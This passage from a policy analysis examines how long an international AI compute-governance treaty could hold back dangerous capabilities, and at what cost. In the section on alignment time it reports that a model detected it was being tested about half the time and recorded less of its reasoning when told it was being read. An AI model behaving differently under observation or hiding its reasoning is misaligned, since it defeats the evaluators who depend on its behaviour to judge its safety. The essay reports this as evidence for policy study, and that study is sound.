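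A regime can hold longer by lowering its limits as training gets cheaper. To keep its original margin, it would have to divide both the training thresholds and the permitted cluster size by g every year. The next table shows these reductions for the draft agreement with g = 3, using the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Years after the start | Training ban | Monitoring starts | Largest unmonitored cluster | Price of that cluster |
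|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s | $500,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | 3.3×10^21 | 5.3 | $167,000 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 1.1×10^21 | 1.8 | $56,000 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | 3.7×10^20 | 0.6 | $19,000 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^22 | 1.2×10^20 | 0.2 | $6,000 |

By the third year, anyone who owned a single H100 would have to declare it. By the fourth, inspectors would have to approve training runs about the size of AlphaFold's, unless the regime exempted scientific tools. At a rate of 10 times a year, the cluster limit would fall below one H100 after 14 months. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. These concerns are their main reason for restricting research.

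A regime with a large margin does not have to start lowering its limit immediately. If the only aim were to keep Grok 4's abilities from people with 16 H100s, the limit could stay unchanged for about seven years at a rate of 3. Cuts would bring it down to a single H100 two and a half years after that. Waiting is risky because the assessor may have misjudged the rate, and because a sudden improvement in methods could use up the margin all at once.

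Under the draft, the head of its technical body could change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. Scher and colleagues already consider it possible that the cluster limit will be cut to eight H100s. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) also calls for regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly. It would use tests of finished models to adjust the thresholds, but not as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can miss unknown risks.

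Lowering the limit in a treaty is much easier than finding the hardware it newly covers. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into stopping misuse of monitored chips, keeping track of new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits fall. Smaller clusters are harder to distinguish from their surroundings. The other two tasks don't depend much on cluster size, because inspectors can watch each known chip individually and new chips come from a few factories.

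| H100-equivalents | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres that draw at least as much power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers, unusual on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between the figures above and below |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

These counts come from a 2023 estimate for the whole world and include data centres that do no AI work. They leave out other buildings with similar electricity use, millions of which use about as much as 100 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. They note that this result comes from a single piece of open research and that intelligence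 agencies may do better.

Each time a regime lowered its limit, inspectors would also have to search again for hidden chips. A regime that tracks all new chips would otherwise need to search only once, when it begins. People who lawfully kept 12 H100s under the old limit would violate a new limit of eight, and inspectors may have no record of these owners. A regime that expects to lower its limit should therefore register small clusters from the start, even if it doesn't restrict them at first.

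Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, question whether governments need to defend a fixed level of capability. Better methods also make the largest training runs more productive, so the most capable models keep improving. They think governing this moving frontier will probably be enough. That may work for a regime that lets leading developers continue under supervision and use their better models for defence, but it does not work for a treaty that halts the frontier, or for a harm that better models do not make harder to cause.

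### How one failure leads to another

The inputs to the formula are not independent. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges which of them cause or worsen others. He also rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Failures |
|---|---|
| Possible | Owners defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter violators |
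| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new ones; developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
| Almost impossible | Training methods keep improving; a new approach needs far less compute; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI systems that can keep themselves running |

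According to Barnett, eight of the other 14 failures can lead directly to the development of a dangerous model, which can in turn lead to its release. Development and release are almost impossible to reverse, but several of the failures that lead to them are easier to reverse. For example, if a state refused inspections, other governments could no longer check whether its researchers were obeying the restrictions. The restrictions might then collapse, and training methods would keep improving. Diplomats could still reverse the refusal, but not the discoveries the researchers had made.

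Some failures also reinforce each other. Losing track of chips makes states less willing to accept inspections, because they suspect their rivals of hiding some. Fewer inspections make the missing chips more dangerous. In the formula, this raises S, and it may also raise g if the mistrust weakens the research restrictions. Varying one input at a time misses this effect, so an assessor should also calculate a case in which several inputs get worse together.

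Barnett's ratings are judgements without probabilities, so they cannot be used as numbers in the formula. They are more useful for deciding what to protect first. A government with limited resources should worry more about a new training method or a dangerous model than about a refused inspection that seems equally serious, because it may get another chance to inspect.

He also argues that nobody can see a point of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, or how to measure whether a model could start a chain of increasingly dangerous successors. The holding-time formula can estimate when an actor will be able to match Grok 4, because the compute for Grok 4 is roughly known, but for a capability that no model has, C is a guess. At a rate of 3, 16 H100s would take almost ten years to reach that capability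 if C were 10^28 FLOP, and three and a half years if it were 10^25.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clearer signal, though a regime that starts too early restricts harmless work. If governments wait, the dangerous model may already exist by the time they act, and tightening the controls then would not restore the time the regime could have held.

### Signs that a limit is failing

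The most direct evidence that a holding-time estimate is too optimistic would come from training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the draft permits under inspection. Scher and colleagues intend these runs partly to show whether methods are improving despite the ban on research. If the best permitted model using 10^23 FLOP one year matches the previous year's best at 3×10^23, the compute needed has fallen threefold in a year, which gives the assessor a new measurement of g.

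| Sign | What to change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Permitted models improve each year without using more compute | Raise g to match |
| Inspectors find methods in training code that are not on the approved list | Raise g, because banned research has continued |
| A developer releases a model that its declared chips could not have trained | Raise S or g, depending on how the developer did it |
| Chips turn up that sales records and declarations do not explain | Raise S |
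| Developers train large models across many small sites | Count separate small clusters together in S |
| A leading model's weights leak | Set the holding time to zero for what the model can do |
| AI systems take over much of AI research | Raise g sharply and monitor inference |
| States close sites to inspectors, or researchers move to countries that refuse inspections | Widen the range for both S and g |

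Several of these trends began before any such treaty existed. Barnett points to chip smuggling, rapid growth in the number of AI chips in smaller countries, published research on training across scattered sites, and companies' efforts to automate AI research.

The absence of signs is weaker evidence, because a violator with a new method would not submit it to inspectors and a state that had stolen a model would not announce it. Measurements from permitted runs therefore give a minimum for g, not its likely value.

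Governments also need time to respond to a sign. The draft gives states 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into declared buildings. If a lower limit took as long to enforce, the compute needed would fall in that time by a factor of 1.4 at a threefold annual decline, or 2.1 at a tenfold annual decline. Each cut to the limit would therefore have to begin about four months before it was needed, based on a forecast.

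## Judging whether the delay is worth its cost

The time a regime gains has little value if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose that criminals will be able to run a dangerous hacking model in six months, and that hospitals need two years to secure their computers against it. If the hospitals start work today, they will be exposed for 18 months:

months exposed = months the defence takes − months until the capability spreads.

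A regime that holds the model back for another year cuts the hospitals' exposure to six months. But if they wait for the first attacks before doing anything, they will be exposed for two years with or without the regime. The regime would still give them an extra year without attacks, but that probably isn't enough to justify a worldwide system of inspections.

People who disagree about delay often have different dangers in mind. Society can prepare for criminals who have better hacking tools, for example by securing hospitals, and the dispute is over how long that takes. Such defenses will not help much if the danger is an AI system that nobody can control. In that case, researchers need the time to learn how to control it.

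### Preparing for misuse

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments are wrong to try to hold back dangerous capabilities indefinitely. Regulators can watch the most advanced models by concentrating on a few huge clusters, however far the technology advances. But to contain a fixed capability, such as the ability to engineer smallpox, they have to control more people every year, because reproducing it keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

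She does not oppose delay itself. She calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its spread an *adaptation buffer*, which is close to what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. She suggests lengthening it by having developers keep new models private for longer and having forecasters identify dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders can start work sooner. She says her view is not far from that of people who want to delay open releases by a year or two.

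The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restricting access gains a few months' delay at most, because open-weight models follow closed ones so closely. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also warn that one breakthrough in cheap training could make access restrictions collapse, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

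Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from computer security. When self-spreading malware first appeared, governments did not restrict access to computers. Instead, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing repairs. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years. Attackers can use them too, but defenders have benefited more because they have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

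The "few months" is a fair estimate for export controls or delayed releases, but not for a worldwide ban on large training runs, which would also bind open-weight developers and might hold for years. Even that ban would come too late to keep people from getting the hacking skills of a model like Kimi K3, which anyone can already download.

Neither Toner nor Kapoor and Narayanan estimate how long the defensive work would take, although the argument depends on it. Past emergencies give a rough idea.

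Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, but their customers take much longer to install the fix. Microsoft released one in March 2017 for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack, yet two months later the attack hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Open models now trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. That is enough time for a software company to fix what a leading model finds in its products, but too little for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan consider badly defended, some of which would have to replace whole systems. Automated defence might be faster, but Pilz and colleagues point out that it may first need legal permission to enter sensitive networks and act there without human approval.

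DNA screening depends even more on politics. Companies that make DNA to order can already compare each request with known dangerous sequences, but it is hard to get every supplier to do so, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Toner's example of a good rule comes from the 2023 US executive order on AI, which lasted less than 15 months. Two or three years would be plenty of time to pass and enforce a screening law, but only if legislators act.

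Vaccines take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials received authorisation in December 2020, less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, but a year later fewer than half the world's people had received a full course. Nobody can prepare a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has yet to design. Toner therefore suggests more general preparations, such as antivirals that work against many viruses, factories that can quickly switch products, better monitoring of outbreaks and stockpiles of protective equipment. A government could fill a warehouse with masks in a year, but nobody can reliably predict when research will produce broad antivirals.

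A regime that holds for several years could therefore last long enough for most of the work on software and DNA orders, but only part of the work on medicine. In response to proposals for adaptation, Scher and colleagues argue that at least one new technology, possibly biological weapons, will very probably be too dangerous and too hard to defend against. They add that attackers may have the better tools first even where defenders eventually win. This is a good argument for delaying such a capability while adaptation continues, but not for neglecting adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

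Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also leaves out the risk of AI systems taking control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

### Learning to control advanced AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants developers to have more time for *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or hack anything, so researchers could have learned little from them about more dangerous systems. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so they are worth studying. If a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached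 critical capabilities, and they used it well, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he proposes for the time, including more testing and research into what happens inside a model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes that developers continue to train models, but more slowly, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check its practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace, with government support where competition law gets in the way, and governments would try to reach agreement with China.

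Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a year or two is much too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks this probably requires an international agreement. His group's proposal, *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the underlying deal as a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries scale up gradually.

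There is little evidence about who is right. Researchers have no agreed test of whether they have solved the problem, so nobody can extrapolate from past progress as they can with computing power. The methods for checking individual models are also poor. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. If researchers still cannot reliably tell a safe model from one that behaves well only during tests, a year or two seems optimistic for solving the whole problem.

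Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They recommend preparing for a pause of decades, because governments can end it early if alignment turns out to be easier than they feared. AI systems could perhaps finish the alignment research much sooner, but Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to do the research, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

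Amodei's point about weak models also applies to the plan from Scher and colleagues. A halt before anyone has trained a dangerous model would leave researchers with only today's systems to study, perhaps for decades. If the most serious problems appear only in more capable systems, researchers might learn little for much of that time. Scher and colleagues could reply that there is plenty to do, since researchers have not yet stopped today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. The value of the delay therefore depends largely on whether lessons from current models apply to much stronger ones, and testing that would require training the stronger models the plan is meant to prevent.

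The proposals would gain very different amounts of time. Lifland used his group's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of several measures in Amodei's second essay. The main measure is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new, significantly better model to help build the next one. The table also includes the *hardwired pause*, a proposal from October 2026 to replace the chips used for training with chips that can only run existing models.

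| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The AI Futures Project's plan | Superintelligence | 10 years |
| Hardwired pause | Training of new frontier models | A decade or more |
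| Draft agreement of November 2025 | Superintelligence | Potentially decades |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the one for the late training run is slightly too low. The last three rows are the proposals' goals, not forecasts. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would be far shorter than the year or two that Amodei asked for in September. He would let a government agency lengthen it substantially, and he also wants other limits, but the extension and those limits would have to provide most of the time.

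The draft agreement has the opposite problem, because it may aim for more than it can deliver. If the compute needed for training falls threefold each year, the agreement would stop someone with 16 H100s from training a model as capable as Grok 4 for about seven years. To extend that to 20 years, its restrictions on research would have to slow the fall to about 1.5-fold a year. Keeping superintelligence out of their reach for 20 years would require slowing it to about 1.7-fold, if training superintelligence takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. Scher and colleagues are probably right that chip limits without research limits cannot last for decades, but nobody has shown that governments can slow research this much.

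### What happened with centrifuges and encryption

Two earlier attempts to control a technology show that only some things spread whatever governments do. Critics of delay often make the broader claim that technology spreads regardless.

A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form to separate out the isotope that a nuclear weapon needs. Engineers developed the basic machine in the 1960s. Urenco, founded in 1971 by British, Dutch and German partners, later sold enrichment commercially. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts how Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Urenco subcontractor, took designs home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

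Theft was not the main reason centrifuges spread. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, a 2014 study of centrifuge programmes by the MIT nuclear scientist Kemp, argues that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing overtook what had once been the most advanced engineering. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently. Secret programmes are also extremely hard to detect.

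But most of those countries did not build a bomb. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed the centrifuge but not weapons. Kemp attributes this to their alliances and trade with countries that opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, the lack of a serious threat to their security, and international disapproval, which most states had written into the Nonproliferation Treaty of 1970. He wants governments to pay less attention to equipment and more to why states want nuclear weapons. But Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons, and doubts that one article will end the dispute.

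The centrifuge case therefore supports delay, provided that governments use the extra time. The technical barrier lasted for perhaps 10 or 20 years, and by then most states had political reasons not to use what they could build. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Barriers also last longer against badly organised actors. Kemp says that Libya and possibly Iraq struggled mainly because their own institutions were weak, and that technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse.

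Similar politics might restrain states that are able to train a banned AI model, because they too have allies and trade to lose, but a criminal group has neither. A centrifuge programme also takes years and needs factories, engineers and uranium, while a published model can reach thousands of people in a day. Kapoor and Narayanan describe enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around and say that AI has no equivalent. If Kemp is right, the nuclear bottleneck was weaker than they suggest. AI does have a physical bottleneck for large training runs, though not for running a finished model.

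Encryption is a closer comparison for finished models. The United States classified strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for several years and dropped the case in 1996. Officials also proposed requiring a way for the government to read encrypted messages. Protesters printed the code of one encryption method on T-shirts to show how absurd it was to control something so easy to copy. By 2000, court rulings and executive decisions had removed most of the restrictions. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

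The controls on encryption software lasted less than a decade after the software was public and did not keep it from anyone determined to get it. Kapoor and Narayanan also take the episode as a warning against exaggerated fears, since the technology proved enormously useful. That inference is weaker, because encryption is mainly a means of protection. Its spread helped defenders at least as much as criminals, and the same might not be true of a model that designs pathogens.

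Published weights and training methods are information, like the encryption software PGP, and governments will probably fail if they try to recall them. A large training run needs equipment, money and an organisation, as a uranium centrifuge plant does, so controls can delay it. The spread of AI capabilities may be inevitable over several decades, but that does not mean that every state will use them or that defenders will be no better prepared by then.

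### Whether a pause leads to a sudden jump

A pause might also make AI more dangerous when it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, describes this objection, usually called *compute overhang*. During a pause, manufacturers keep making better chips and researchers keep having ideas, and when it ends, developers use all of these at once. Gradual progress lets people find and correct mistakes in fairly simple systems, but after a jump they would face a system far beyond anything they had studied.

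The size of the jump after a pause depends on which kinds of progress the pause doesn't stop. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and a common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If both trends continued through a two-year ban on large training runs, computing capacity would grow 6.8-fold and training would become nine times as efficient. A developer with the same share of the world's chips could then carry out a run with 61 times as much effective compute as soon as the ban ended. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same level in several steps over the two years.

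Lifland estimates that a company that postpones a training run by six weeks but continues its other research loses only two or three days. The later run benefits from most of what the company has learned in the meantime.

One reply is to control the stock of chips as well as their use. The draft agreement's production cap and research restrictions would slow the build-up of both chips and methods. The hardwired pause goes further on chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by some of the researchers behind the proposal, says factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would phase out the old ones so nobody could use them to restart the race. Co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that the new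 chips would restrict certain operations that training requires and could be set to run only approved models.

Some of these chips could have the design and weights of one approved model built into their circuits. That would suit a regime that expects attackers to break into any computer, because someone who took over such a chip still could not load another model onto it. But replacing the existing stock would take years, and a country that left the agreement in the meantime could use the old chips immediately. The plan also does not stop ideas from accumulating. Its supporters say the pause could last for a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

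Another reply is to lift the restrictions in stages, so that each new model is only somewhat stronger than the last. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting their ban: several years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring. Such a project could move slowly even if it had huge amounts of unused computing power. This answers the objection if the pause ends by agreement, but if the agreement collapses because a member cheats or withdraws, the former members will probably race, using every chip and idea they have saved. The designers of a regime that leaves training chips in place therefore need to be confident that it will end in an orderly way.

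A slowdown like the one Amodei proposes would create less overhang, because developers would keep using new chips and methods as they appeared. It would also give researchers less time to catch up.

### What the regime costs

Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons to be wary of what they call extraordinary interventions. Such measures restrict people over harms that have not happened yet, burden companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and often rely on emergency powers that avoid normal democratic checks. The more of these features a measure has, the better its justification should be. They note that the nuclear regime has needed an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They also expect governments that want to contain AI to demand more and more control, first over chips, then over open-weight models, access to closed models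 and the movement of researchers.

The draft agreement already includes some of this. Inspectors would examine developers' code and interview researchers about their work, and if the limits were lowered as training became cheaper, the limits would eventually cover ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers and that inspections could expose sensitive information. They reply that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and inspect nuclear sites. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology. That is a serious consideration for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for others the inspections are a definite loss of freedom in return for protection against something that may never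 happen.

Barnett adds that arms-control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors went to military facilities and did not question civilian scientists about their ideas.

The lost benefits are harder to measure. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Rodriguez points out that a halt to stronger models would leave the current ones available, and businesses and scientists have barely begun to use them. The draft agreement would also exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

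Whether a delay saves more lives than it loses depends heavily on the danger it prevents, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, so that each year of delay loses 600,000 lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it loses if each year of it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.007 percentage points. Scher and colleagues start from a chance of about 10 per cent, so even a very small reduction would be enough. Suppose instead that the delay prevents a 5 per cent annual chance of an attack that kills a million people. It would then save an average of 50,000 lives a year, far fewer than the 600,000 it loses.

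The 1 per cent is a guess, and many people distrust calculations that multiply small probabilities by enormous losses. But the comparison suggests that a long, general halt is hard to justify by the risk of misuse alone, so its supporters need to argue openly that AI may escape human control. Toner makes a similar complaint about advocates of nonproliferation, who in her experience often talk about terrorists when they are at least as worried about AI taking over.

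A halt would also protect the companies that are already ahead. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy, who expects that under a freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Bellamy is a scientist at an institute in the United Arab Emirates that develops open models and estimates that it is six months behind the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, calls a privately coordinated slowdown a way to "lock in the advantage" of a few companies. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow development.

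These critics compete with the leading companies or buy their products, so they have their own interests, but their argument fits the draft agreement well. The leaders could keep selling their existing models, while a rival six months behind when the agreement took effect could not lawfully catch up by training a model of the same size. A hardwired pause could limit competition even more, because a few approved models might be built into much of the world's hardware. Governments would probably have to regulate the owners of those models as monopolies, however long the pause lasted and however good its inspections were.

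The last major drawback of a delay is that it gives an advantage to those who cheat. Astral Codex Ten notes that the developers most concerned about safety are also the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one holds them back the most. Rodriguez describes the same problem among companies. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

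Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be about twice as far behind, 13 to 14 months, if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too, though perhaps not as much. It concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

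This argument works for a modest slowdown but not for a long halt. A follower that can no longer copy still makes some progress, and given enough years it will overtake a leader that has stopped. A secret project has the same advantage over countries that stop under a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that governments may one day have to choose between the risk that a hidden rival builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves. Fear of a hidden project could break up the treaty even if no such project existed.

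Governments that cannot decide yet can take less burdensome steps that keep the choice open. Barnett recommends that they locate existing chips, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, keep chip production in a few places, fund research into monitoring, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and start exchanging information with rivals. Some of these steps would be useful even if nobody ever imposed a halt. But these steps cannot keep the choice open forever, because a developer may train or publish a dangerous model while governments are still deciding.

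### When delay reduces harm and when it only postpones it

Delay is likely to reduce harm if:

- no accessible model has the dangerous capability yet
- defenders or alignment researchers have specific work to do, with the money and legal authority to do it, and can expect to finish before the regime fails
- the harm would be so large or so hard to defend against that even a small reduction in its likelihood justifies years of inspections and lost benefits
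- the regime covers the states most likely to overtake its members
- governments limit the build-up of chips and methods during the delay and have agreed how to lift the restrictions in stages.

It is likely only to postpone harm if:

- the capability keeps getting cheaper and the people it threatens wait for the first attack before they prepare
- the work depends on laws that no government is willing to pass
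- developers only put off training while they continue to collect chips and ideas
- nobody can say what result would make it safe to end the delay.
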